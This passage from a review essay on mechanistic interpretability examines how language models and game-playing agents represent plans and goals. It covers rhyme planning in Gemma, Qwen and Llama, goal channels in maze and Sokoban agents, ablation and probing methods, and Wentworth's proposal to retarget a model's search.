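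Ma and Rui had each model complete 1,200 couplets and trained probes to predict the model's rhyme word from one layer's activations at one position. In the largest models, probes did much better at the newline than at the first words of the second line, even though those words are closer to the rhyme. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest gap in accuracy between the newline and the first new word grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. The largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models also had a clear gap, but those with 8 billion parameters or fewer didn't. As a control, Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text. When predicting eight tokens ahead, the average distance to the rhyme, these probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

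The patching results conflict with the probe results, which suggest that the largest model in every family plans at the newline. Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines end in different words, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran a model on one prompt, replaced its activations at one position with those from the other prompt, and sampled the second line 20 times for each pair. The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the other prompt's word when they replaced the activations in every layer at that position.

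| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the largest Gemma model depends much on the newline for the rhyme. The others take the rhyme from the last word of the first line, which they can still attend to. A probe can also decode the rhyme from their newline activations, perhaps just because the newline attends to the word before it, but these models barely use that information.

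In the large Gemma model, replacing the last word one layer at a time works well in the early layers but much less well from about layer 30 of 62, where replacing the newline starts to work. The newline effect peaks at 63% in layer 33. That figure is uncertain because there are only five pairs of prompts (the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%), but the shift from the last word to the newline occurs in all five.

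Several checks support this result. Replacing the comma between the last word and the newline had almost no effect. Ma and Rui also steered the models by adding the average difference in activations between two rhyme sounds. Doing this at the newline produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40 of the Gemma model, and almost never in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models. Inserting zeros or activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather didn't produce the substituted rhyme either, although they ran those two controls on the last word, not the newline.

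### Heads that carry the rhyme

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme information to the newline in the large Gemma model. Replacing any single head's output at the newline had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly the newline attends to the last word. The top three had attention weights of 0.95 to 0.99. Replacing these three together had almost no effect, but replacing the top five made the model produce the substituted rhyme in 46% of lines.

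In a stricter test, Ma and Rui isolated the route from the last word through the heads. They changed only the last word's activations, recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the newline, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. The substituted rhyme appeared in 57% of lines, about 90% of the effect of replacing the newline's whole activation at its best layer. Random sets of heads and the small networks that process each token separately had no effect. Using the top 15 heads instead of five lowered the rate to 32%.

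Like the prominent head in Leela, these five heads move information between positions. They carry the sound of a word already in the prompt, so finding them doesn't show where the model picks "appear" as a rhyme for "fear". The patching score also measures only the rhyme, not whether the rest of the line leads up to it. The newline may therefore hold only a constraint on the last word, rather than a specific word as it did in Claude.

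In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found a pronounced newline effect only in Gemma 3 27B and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 70B don't have such a site, so size alone can't explain which models do.

In the 9-billion-parameter model, Maar and colleagues found two heads that carry information about the rhyme forward from the end of the first line. In a couplet whose first line ends in "brick", steering at the newline toward words like "rain" changed the model's preferred ending from "every trick" to "sun and rain". Without steering, giving these two heads the outputs they would have had under steering reproduced 89% of the shift in preference. Across four couplets, the figure ranged from 59% to 93%. For questions, where the planned word is the answer, different heads accounted for most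 of the effect, so these two heads weren't a general-purpose planning component.

### Does the planned rhyme shape the line?

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts an early representation of a later word, such as a rhyme, as planning only if it has two effects. It must cause the model to produce that word later (forward planning) and to choose preceding words that prepare for it (backward planning).

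Their simplest test checks whether a model chooses "a" or "an" to fit the word it will write next. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Setting the features for the planned word to zero made models fail on cases they had solved. Multiplying those features by five improved results on cases they had failed, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that these two have a weaker version of the same mechanism.

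Couplets gave a different result. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme in about 40% of lines in the larger models, whose normal success rate was about 60%. This is forward planning, but the words leading up to the rhyme suited it no better than those the model wrote without steering. The traces suggest this is because the model begins the second line with little planning, then retrieves the rhyme from the first line as it nears the end. Occasionally, a feature for a word such as "night" was active a little earlier, before the phrase "in the night".

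Maar and colleagues are more optimistic and conclude that models plan from 1 billion parameters up. They deleted the first line and the final rhyme word from couplets the models had written, then asked the models to complete the rest. All the models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the unfinished lines favored that rhyme. But this test can't show how early the preparation began. A line may favor "trick" only because the model chose "enduring every" just before it. The two heads in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model also have most of their effect toward the end of the line, which fits planning over a few words better than planning a whole line.

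There is little evidence of early planning in smaller models. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features for "habit" had a causal effect only immediately before that word, so the model had improvised. But the same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. In a program that sorts pairs by their second element, suppressing features for a "1" that came several tokens later made the model write a closing bracket instead of a comma.

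Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, replaced the newline's activations at every layer of this small Gemma model with those from a poem that had a different rhyme. The line the model then wrote took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the edit. Jacopin also injected a word at the newline in three small models. The word appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them. An edit can therefore strongly affect the next token without changing any plan for the end of the line.

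### Planning a word is not searching for a line

A planned word is an endpoint, like the flag's square in the robot's game, and a model can represent an endpoint without finding a route to it. To search for a line, a model would have to compare several possible continuations, and none of the rhyme experiments found a model doing this. Hanna and Ameisen similarly argue that most earlier work on hidden planning looks for evidence of a goal, not for reasoning toward it.

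Claude comes closest to search, because it had two candidate words active at once and used one of them to choose the words leading up to it. But "rabbit" and "habit" could both come from a learned association with the sound of "grab it", and nothing shows that Claude compared the lines that each word would require.

A language model also has little need to search when it writes a rhyme. One bad push can make a Sokoban level unsolvable, but most openings of a line can still lead to a rhyme, and the model can refer back to the first line throughout. Failing to find search in rhyming is therefore weak evidence about whether language models search in tasks where early mistakes are hard to recover from.

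### Goals and routes in a language-model agent

Navigation is closer to the problems that the game-playing networks solve. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids written as text. The model had the whole grid in its input and wrote out its reasoning before acting.

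The researchers trained probes on a few formatting tokens at the end of the prompt. A nonlinear probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares. It found most goal squares but often marked neighboring squares as goals too, so the information about the goal's location seems approximate. Another probe predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, though, because routes often repeat a direction and even a rough idea of where the goal lies would help.

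The team then patched in activations from grids where the goal or the agent was in a different position. Patching a single layer at the formatting tokens didn't change the agent's actions. Patching worked only when they replaced all layers, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the action. Replacing all layers at the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid. In these preliminary experiments, the team found no compact goal representation they could overwrite, unlike Mini and colleagues, who overwrote one in the maze agent.

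### Values that don't determine the action

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked whether language-model agents that choose badly lack the information to choose well. They studied GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 in two tasks. In Grid, an agent crosses a five-by-five board with obstacles. It sees only the neighboring squares, but its prompt records everything it has seen so far. In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated online store for a product that matches a description. The agents often repeated themselves. In Grid, the smaller Qwen agent alternated between the same two actions for a stretch in 81% of its runs.

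The researchers measured an action's value by what it leads to. In Grid, a move has a higher value if it leaves fewer steps to the goal, counting unseen squares as free. They trained a linear probe to read the values of all four moves from the activations at the end of the prompt. In WebShop, they had the model continue 40 times from each of several products it might click, averaged the final scores for each product, and trained a probe to pick the better of two products. They then compared the probe's preferred action with the agent's.

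| Task and model | Probe right, agent wrong | Agent right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5 7 billion | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5 32 billion | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 7 billion | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 32 billion | 39.8% | 9.5% |

The probe for Grid probably didn't compute the routes itself, because it ranked moves correctly even where an obstacle made a detour necessary, which would be hard for a linear probe to compute from a plain record of the board. Other linear probes could use the same activations to estimate the distance from each open square to the goal. These estimates are much like the distance map in the imaginary robot's forty channels. An agent that used such a map would only need to step to the neighboring square with the lowest number, but these agents often didn't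 do so.

The comparison favors the probe, because Luo and colleagues trained it on the correct answers but didn't train the agents on the task. Some of what the probe reads may be a by-product of processing the board that the model has never learned to use for choosing moves. If so, the probe would still be a poor guide to how the agent decides. The researchers recorded GPT-OSS-20B's activations before it wrote any reasoning, so the model could also have gone wrong between that point and its action.

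To test whether the values could affect decisions, they first pushed the activations in the direction the probe reads, which had limited and inconsistent effects. They then tried a method called Natural Value Transport. In Grid, they took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one square was blocked. From these pairs, they learned how activations usually change when the values of the moves change, and applied that change during a decision. This shifted the agents' preferences toward the better move more consistently, especially in later layers. Neither random changes of the same size nor a version trained on mismatched values and activations had the same effect. The direction from which a probe can read a value is therefore not necessarily the one that changes the choice.

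It is less clear that the successful edit changes only a value. Blocking a square also changes what the model represents about the board, and Luo and colleagues accept that their pairs may differ in more than value. The edit might make a bad move look blocked, which would change a belief, as editing the maze agent's channel 55 probably does.

Finally, the researchers used the probe to pick an action and the edit to push the agent toward it. On 100 Grid maps, the smaller Qwen agent's success rate rose from 14% to 30%, GPT-OSS-20B's from 58% to 64%, and the larger Qwen agent's from 59% to 68%. On these maps, the researchers also replaced moves into known obstacles with the highest-scoring valid move, which may account for part of the gain. In WebShop, the larger Qwen agent's average score rose from 0.358 to 0.452, and the other two improved less. The edits changed up to 55% of the decisions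 they targeted, which suggests that the agents can act on this kind of information, though they often don't in normal operation.

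## Why a localized effect need not mean a separate component

In the cases so far, researchers found where a network held information about a goal or plan, and they could usually change the network's behavior by editing that information there. None of them removed a planner while leaving the rest of the network working. The table compares six of the networks.

| Network | What researchers localized | Where | A causal test | What survived removal | Strongest claim supported |
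|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze agent | The cheese's location | 11 of 128 channels in one layer | Copying in a different location changed the move in 40% of mazes | Most cheese-seeking, after zeroing channel 55 | Stored and used there |
| Heist agent | Places still to visit | 13 of 32 channels in one layer | Zeroing a region kept the agent out every time | Navigation to other regions | Stored and used there |
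| Leela | The move after the opponent's reply | That move's target square; 1 of 360 heads often passes it on | Patching the square lowered the log odds by 1.88 | 55.6% of the early solutions tested, after cutting links in two heads | Stored and used there, in some puzzles |
| Sokoban agent | Whole routes for boxes | 59 of 96 recurrent channels | Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time | Some levels, though resetting the 59 channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6% | Stored and used there, with much of the process traced |
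| Claude 3.5 Haiku | A planned rhyme word | Features at one token | An injected word ended the line in 70% of poems | Rhyming, with the other candidate word | Stored and used there, in some poems |
| Gemma 3 27B | The coming rhyme | 5 heads that carry it to the newline | Replacing their outputs together changed the rhyme in 46% of lines | The original rhyme, after replacing any one head | Stored and used there |

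"Stored and used there" means that the listed places hold the information and that changing it there changes what the network does. All six networks meet this standard at least some of the time. The experiments do not show, for any of the networks, that the process that produces the information runs only in those places, or that a researcher could remove it cleanly.

The fractions in the table measure different things, so they don't show which network is the most localized. The mouse's eleven channels are a share of the channels in one of its fifteen layers, while the Sokoban agent's 59 are a share of all its recurrent channels. Leela's one head in 360 includes only the most prominent head carrying the information and leaves out the 78 piece-movement heads.

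The way researchers searched also affects how localized a result looks. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, in which researchers start with a network's parts and try to work out what each one does, from concept-based interpretability, in which they start with a concept and look for parts that match it. Most of these studies started with a concept, such as the cheese or the third move. Researchers who search this way can stop once they find a good match, and may miss other parts that contribute. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 of the Sokoban agent's channels and found the plan in most of them.

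### A unit that every decision passes through

Suppose the robot from the invented board game has to go around a wall, to the left or to the right. Its network has a hundred units. Ninety-nine evaluate different routes, and each outputs +1 for left or −1 for right. The hundredth adds these outputs, and the robot goes left if the total is positive and right if it is negative. On one board, 60 units output +1 and 39 output −1, so the total is 21.

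If a researcher removes one of the ninety-nine units, the total becomes 20 or 22 and the robot still goes left. Removing fifty of them at random would usually leave "left" ahead. But removing the hundredth unit always makes the total 0, so the robot can't choose. Copying that unit's value from a board where "right" wins reverses the decision every time, and a probe can read the decision from it perfectly. By each of these tests the hundredth unit looks like the planner, although the other ninety-nine evaluated all the routes.

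The hundredth unit is a separable component, since a programmer could replace it with one line of code that adds numbers, but it doesn't plan. It is a mistake to name a part after the behavior that disappears without it, because the part may perform only one simple step of that behavior. A researcher could avoid this mistake by holding the ninety-nine outputs fixed and changing the board. The total would stay the same, so the hundredth unit can't be finding routes by itself.

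The Sokoban agent's pooled-next-action channels are a bottleneck of this kind. Editing them steers the agent almost perfectly, but they only collect a move that the path channels have already computed.

Leela's head L12H12 depends on other parts of the network in a less obvious way. In a standard transformer, an attention weight depends on the information at the two squares it connects. Jenner and colleagues explain that Leela also has a mechanism called smolgen, a small network that takes in all 64 squares and adjusts the attention scores. So the whole board can affect which square L12H12 takes information from. Smolgen may not be essential for identifying the third move's target, since the ordinary part of the attention score is enough to do so. But earlier layers still had to put the relevant information on the two squares.

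### Parts that compensate or cancel out

Removing a part can also make it look less important than it is. Suppose two units can each supply the flag's location, and the second becomes active only when the first is inactive. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both makes the robot lose track of the flag. Researchers call it self-repair when the rest of the network compensates for damage in this way.

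Leela shows at least some compensation, because the correct move lost first place in more puzzles when a link in a second head was cut along with the one in L12H12 than when the L12H12 link was cut alone. Sandmann and colleagues' results don't show whether the second head responds to the damage or contributes all the time. A researcher could find out by recording the second head's output with the L12H12 link intact and with it cut. If the output grew after the cut, that would be self-repair in the strict sense.

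In Gemma 3 27B, the five rhyme heads had a clear effect together but no measurable effect individually, so testing them only one at a time would have suggested that none mattered. Cruz similarly warns that patching in Leela picks up direct effects but may miss indirect ones that many parts share.

Conversely, removing two parts together may leave the output unchanged even though removing either one alone would change it (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). For example, one part might add 5 to a move's score while the other subtracts 5. Removing either would shift the score by 5, so each would look important in a test of single parts, but removing both would leave the score as it was.

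### Damage from the replacement value

An ablated part still passes a value to the rest of the network, and that value can itself disrupt behavior. Suppose a unit is 5 when the flag is on the left and 7 when it is on the right, and the next layer subtracts 6 to get −1 or 1. Setting the unit to zero gives −6, a value the later layers never received in training. The robot might then walk into a wall, even though the unit encoded only which side the flag was on. Setting the unit to 6 would remove the same information but give the next layer a harmless 0.

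Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from a misleading replacement "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they replace a part's value with the constant a* that does the least damage on average:

a* = argminₐ E[ L( M(x with the part set to a), M(x) ) ]

M(x) is the model's normal output for input x, and L measures how far the altered output is from it. The constant is the same for every input, so it carries no information about any particular input. Any damage from zeroing the part beyond the damage from replacing it with the constant must therefore come from spoofing.

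They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences in which the model must work out who receives something. If Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives away an apple, the answer is John. For the median attention head or feed-forward block, replacing its output with the least harmful constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using its average value, and 17.7% as much as using its value from a randomly chosen input.

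The median part probably has little to do with this task, so these ratios may exaggerate the problem for the parts that matter most. But zeroing also distorted the ranking of parts. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with that of a careful method that replaces only the names in the sentence. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zeroing and 0.907 for the least harmful constant.

This objection applies less strongly to some of the results in the table. In the Heist agent, activations approach zero in normal play. In Leela, zeroing the one link in L12H12 did more damage than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together, which is hard to explain as general disruption. The experiment that blocked the piece-movement heads has a similar control, but it zeroes far more weights at once. Nobody has repeated either Leela experiment with the least harmful constants in place of zeros.

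### The best place to edit may be somewhere else

Early evidence from language models suggests that the best place to change information in a network need not be where it is stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used causal tracing to locate stored facts. This method corrupts a model's input, then restores activations in one part at a time to find where the fact reappears. The results gave no useful guidance on which layer's weights to edit to replace a fact with a new one. In one variant of the task, the tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer was a much better predictor.

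Part of the mismatch may come from weaknesses in the tracing method. Li and Janson report that their form of ablation finds the parts involved in factual recall better than earlier methods. But later studies of planning found the same mismatch with other methods. In Bush and colleagues' nine-layer Sokoban agent, edits worked better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although probes read the plan slightly better in layer 8. Luo and colleagues found that pushing a language model's activations in the direction their probe reads had only limited and inconsistent effects on its choices.

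Localization can still help with editing when researchers understand what a part does. Braun and colleagues used their account of a small language model's weights to change how it predicts emoticons, as intended. They present this as a proof of concept.

An edit may also succeed by working through connections that the network hardly uses otherwise. Mini and colleagues set an activation in channel 55 to 5.5, about nine times the channel's usual peak. A spike that large could attract the mouse through connections too weak to matter at ordinary values. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of the Heist thesis, acknowledges a similar limit on its offset edits.

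Edits with more ordinary values give better evidence. In the maze agent, setting the matching number to 1.0 in all eleven channels worked slightly better than setting one channel to 5.5. Copying activations from another maze is even more natural, because the network produced those values itself. But this combines cheese channels from one maze with the other channels from another, which may never occur in normal play.

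### What a probe's accuracy measures

Probes have a version of this problem, which can be measured unusually directly in chess. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, studied the network that the chess engine Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. They trained several versions of the network, each without any training positions that contained a certain feature, such as only one player having both bishops. Each restricted version then played 9,000 games against a version trained on all the positions. The drop in rating showed how much that feature mattered to the network's strength.

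| Positions withheld from training | Drop in Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one player has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one player has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one player has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colors | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

Probes of the normal network detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, although the bishop pair was worth about twice as many rating points. Across all six features, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the drop in rating was 0.69, which is a rough figure for so few features. Withholding positions may also have removed other useful lessons. Still, the bishop and knight results show that features detected with similar accuracy can differ considerably in importance.

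Researchers often compare a probe with one trained on a network with random weights, as Jenner's team did for Leela. When Pálsson and Björnsson subtracted the accuracy on an untrained network, probe accuracy correlated no better with importance than before. The correlation rose to between 0.83 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe, when they instead subtracted the accuracy on the version trained without the feature. The random network still helps check whether the probe computes the feature itself, but it doesn't measure how much the trained network relies on what the probe finds.

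A failed probe can also mislead. In another experiment, Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild it. As training continued, a linear probe became worse at detecting the white queen in those numbers, even though the network could rebuild the position almost perfectly. The numbers still contained the information, but in a form that a linear probe couldn't read. So when a linear probe finds a plan in only one layer, other layers may hold it too.

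### Puzzles and boards that favor localization

The choice of puzzles probably made L12H12 look more important than it is in chess generally. Filtering raised the share of puzzles in which the first two moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%, and this head matters mostly in those puzzles. As a rough illustration, suppose patching the head lowers the log odds by 0.73 in those puzzles and has no effect in others. Its average effect would then be about 0.61 after filtering, compared with 0.34 before.

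The filter doesn't make the whole finding circular, because Jenner's team chose puzzles by whether two networks could solve them, not by whether a certain square or head mattered. Sandmann and colleagues make the same point about their own puzzles, which included many that Leela gets wrong. The filter can explain why one head dominates the averages, but not easily why the third move's target square matters at all.

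The networks' designs also make plans easier to locate. Some networks have channels that line up with the board, and Leela has a separate list of numbers for every square. Both designs make it natural to store information about a square at that square, so researchers know where to look. Finding a plan at the right place on the board is therefore less surprising than finding it in a small share of the channels. In Sokoban, researchers localized plans to squares but not to a small share of the channels.

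### Doubts that the evidence answers

Most of these problems affect one method more than the others, and in the best cases several methods agree, so the problems don't show that the findings are unreliable. In Leela, patching shows that the network uses the information on a square, and the probe shows that this information concerns a later move. Both results would be misleading only if the two methods failed in different ways at the same place.

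Taufeeque and colleagues found short- and long-term planning channels in four more Sokoban agents, which suggests that the pattern is not an accident of one training run. Evidence from the weights is stronger because it explains why the activations change as they do. In Sokoban, it also led to a successful repair for larger boards, which would be unlikely if the correlation between channels and future moves were a coincidence.

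These arguments make a strong case that the networks store and use information about goals and future moves, but a weaker one that they do so in separate components. In the Sokoban agent, which has the most complete explanation, the same activations serve as both the plan and its value. Better evidence that a plan exists can thus be evidence against a cleanly separable planner. For the other networks, the evidence doesn't settle how separable the process is.

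### An agent without a readable map

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that looks for food and water and avoids predators in a world of 96 by 96 squares. The agent can see only the 9 by 11 squares around it. Its memory is a single list of 512 numbers rather than a board-shaped grid, so a researcher has no obvious place to look for a route.

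The agent behaves in ways that resemble planning. It first explores in widening loops, then returns to places where it found food. Across 7,978 such choices, it preferred places where it had seen more cows and met fewer predators. A linear probe on the 512 numbers predicted the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than a baseline that used its average movement.

Being able to predict the agent's future positions from its memory is only weak evidence of a plan. The researchers didn't edit the memory to test whether the agent uses the predicted positions, and the agent's habits, such as often returning to its starting point, might make its path predictable. The memory also has some structure. The units most useful for predicting future positions partly overlapped with those most useful for past ones, and the two groups separated more clearly over longer intervals.

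The readable positions also depended on an extra training task in which the agent had to report its current location. Without this task, the probe did no better than chance, yet the agent's movement patterns changed little, and the agent performed worse only in large worlds. Either the agent kept track of its location in a form the linear probe couldn't read, or it didn't need to represent its location to move in much the same way. The probe's failure therefore didn't show that the agent was unable to find its way around.

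### Heads and channels may be the wrong units

The parts counted in the table are either ones that engineers built into the network, such as channels and heads, or features from a substitute model. Braun and colleagues instead tried to derive the parts from the network's own weights, using a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix into pieces that add up to the original. Each piece responds to one pattern in the activations and writes one pattern to the output. It looks for pieces such that only a few are needed for any one token and the others can be removed in any combination.

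The model ended up with about 10,000 active pieces and needed an average of 205 of them for each token. Many had a recognizable role, such as responding to the word "it" or to punctuation. Most of the pieces that determine where attention goes had weights in every head of their layer.

One head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. It also does other things, including attending to punctuation. Braun and colleagues found that one pair of pieces produces much of the previous-token behavior in several heads at once. Removing the pair's contribution removed attention to recent tokens in all the heads where that attention had been moderate or strong. The label "previous-token head" therefore fits poorly, because the computation is spread across several heads and is only part of what this one does.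 Some pieces do sit mostly in one head, including a piece that responds to verbs like "is" and "seems".

The same could be true of the planning networks. The five rhyme heads in Gemma 3 27B might be parts of one computation that crosses head boundaries. In the Sokoban agent, the clean pattern for extending a route appears when researchers average many kernels, but most single kernels don't show it. A planner could be a well-defined part of the weights and still look spread across many channels. Nobody has shown this for any network in the table, but the possibility means that a spread across channels or heads doesn't rule out a separable component.

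The decomposition has clear limits. When the researchers kept only the pieces it marked as important for each token, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. They also searched for the most damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces. The difference from the original predictions, where 0 means identical, was 0.83 with 20 steps of search and 25.3 with 160. Braun and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't survive every such attack, but a breakdown this severe means the pieces aren't yet a reliable list of the model's parts.

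### Tests for a separable planner

Four kinds of test would give much stronger evidence that a network contains a separable planner.

The candidate part should be sufficient for planning, meaning that it can plan without help from the rest of the network. A researcher could test this in the Sokoban agent by giving the 59 path channels the positions of walls, boxes and targets while holding the other 37 channels at the least harmful constants. If good routes still formed, the path channels would be sufficient. The existing experiment that reset the 37 channels doesn't test this, because those channels kept responding to the board at every step. The robot's hundredth unit would fail the test because it can't find a route when the other ninety-nine units are fixed.

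If the planner is a separate component, removing it should damage planning and little else. To test this, researchers would need one set of levels that requires planning and another where a simple rule is enough. Suppose removing the part lowers success from 90% to 30% on the first set and from 99% to 97% on the second. That would suggest a specialized planner. If both fell to 30%, the part would probably also do something more basic, such as representing walls. Leela's piece-movement heads would probably fail this test, because they also seem to help the network process the current position. The best result so far comes from the Sokoban agent. In a single specially built level, removing the kernels between two directions stopped the choice between two routes but left both routes intact. This isolates only the selector, not the whole planner.

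The candidate should be complete, meaning that it includes every part that contributes to planning, including backups. Removing it should leave no planning ability, and changing the remaining parts in any combination shouldn't affect the plans. The second requirement is very hard to test fully, because the Sokoban agent's 37 other channels alone have 2³⁷ (about 137 billion) combinations of channels to remove. Researchers would have to test a sample and search for the worst cases, as Braun and colleagues do. The maze agent's cheese channels fail an easier test, since replacing their values changed some moves even when the cheese's location stayed the same.

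A planner with clear inputs and outputs should work when transplanted into another network, or a hand-written planner should work in its place. Taufeeque's team did something close to this when they replaced the Sokoban agent's output stage with a probe of only 135 parameters. Transplanting the planner would be much harder. Two agents trained from different starting weights may use different channels for the same direction, so the researcher would need a translator between them. A powerful translator could learn to plan by itself, as a powerful probe could, so the translator should be simple, and the researcher should check that it fails when connected to a network with random weights. If the second agent then solved levels it had previously failed, including levels with new target positions, the transplanted part would very likely be doing the planning.

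## What an inspector could do with a localized plan or goal

An inspector can learn something from a network without isolating its planner. The Sokoban agent's plan takes up 59 channels that also have other functions, but a researcher can still tell from them where each box will go. How much this helps depends on whether the inspector wants to predict the agent's next actions, identify its goal, change that goal, or rule out planning elsewhere in the network. Researchers have had the most success with predicting actions and the least with ruling out planning elsewhere.

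### Predicting the next actions

The Sokoban agent is the best example. A probe predicted at least 90% of its box moves 50 steps ahead, and Taufeeque and colleagues report that the next-action channels identify its next move almost perfectly.

Sokoban has fixed rules and no chance events, so an inspector could also run a copy of the agent on the same level and watch. Reading the plan is more valuable when the inspector can't simulate what comes next, for example because it depends on how someone answers an email.

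Language-model agents often work in such settings, but their plans are harder to read. In experiments by Arghal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B wrote out its reasoning before each move on a grid. The best probe identified the next move in 41.5% of cases from activations before the reasoning and in 66.5% from activations after it. For five or more moves, the earlier activations worked better, though accuracy was very low. The more accurate next-move prediction is also available only after the model has written its reasoning, which the inspector could read instead.

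### Identifying the goal

Even a perfect prediction of an agent's moves may not reveal its goal. If the cheese and the top-right corner lie along the same path, an inspector could predict the mouse's every step without learning which one attracts it. The Sokoban agent's path channels show where a box will go, but they don't show that the agent favors whichever route connects first.

Looking inside an agent can help distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief. If the robot from the invented board game walks away from the flag, it may be pursuing something else, or it may represent the flag in the wrong place. Arghal and colleagues checked GPT-OSS-20B's mistakes against the map of the grid they decoded from its activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map. This is fairly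 weak evidence, because when the goal lies diagonally across open floor, two of the four moves bring the agent closer, so even an unrelated map would make many mistakes look sensible.

A probe also finds only what a researcher trains it to find. In another test, Arghal and colleagues put a key on grids that had no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves went toward the key. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. They found this attraction by watching the agent, and their map probe couldn't have revealed it because it had categories for the agent, the goal, walls and open floor, but none for keys.

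### Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed changing a model's goal directly. Developers would find the model's internal concept for the goal they want, such as "what the user intends", then find the model's search process and set that concept as its target. If this worked, it wouldn't matter which objective training had produced.

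Developers would still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth doesn't consider retargeting the search robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. He also expects that developers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a half-formed search with the wrong goal became dangerous.

The proposal requires the model to have a general search process, a place where that process takes in its goal (a "goal slot"), and a concept that matches what the developers want. The maze and Sokoban results bear on these assumptions differently.

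The Sokoban agent partly supports the assumption of a single search process, since it uses the same kernels to extend routes for every box. But those kernels handle only routes on a Sokoban board, so the process is far from general. The mouse fits the assumption less well. Nobody has found a search in its network, and when an edit redirects its cheese-seeking to a new square, its tendency to head for the corner still competes with that goal.

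Overwriting one number in the mouse's channel 55 doesn't set the whole goal, because the number specifies a place but not what the mouse does about it. Similarly, researchers have found no activation in the Sokoban agent that holds the instruction "put boxes on targets" and could be changed to "keep boxes off targets". That change would probably require rewriting the kernels that start and extend routes.

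The games hardly test the assumption that models and researchers share concepts. When a channel lines up with the board, each position in it corresponds to a square that a researcher can identify, but "what the user intends" has no such position. Wentworth guesses that models are more likely to have a usable concept for user intention than for human values. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* objects that a model's concepts for what people care about could exist but still be very fuzzy.

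### Objections and replies

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one critic doubted that the important AI systems would rely on a search that developers could retarget. A model that can perform only 10¹⁵ operations can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but heuristics would determine which ones. Changing how the model chooses among them would then achieve little, because the heuristics would still generate plans suited to the old goal. The Sokoban agent has a small-scale version of this problem. Its selection mechanism chooses among routes that the extension kernels have built toward targets, so changing only that mechanism could change the route to a target but wouldn't give the agent a new kind of goal.

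Wentworth replied that heuristics can be general too. A* can get one by temporarily ignoring some constraints, such as the walls of a maze. The straight-line distance then gives a rough estimate of the path length between any two points. The robot could use a similar rule. A flag three columns to the right and two rows up is at least five moves away, and the same calculation works wherever the flag is. But this calculation wouldn't help much if the new goal were to visit every square. The reply is convincing for goals of the same kind as the old one, but less so for other kinds.

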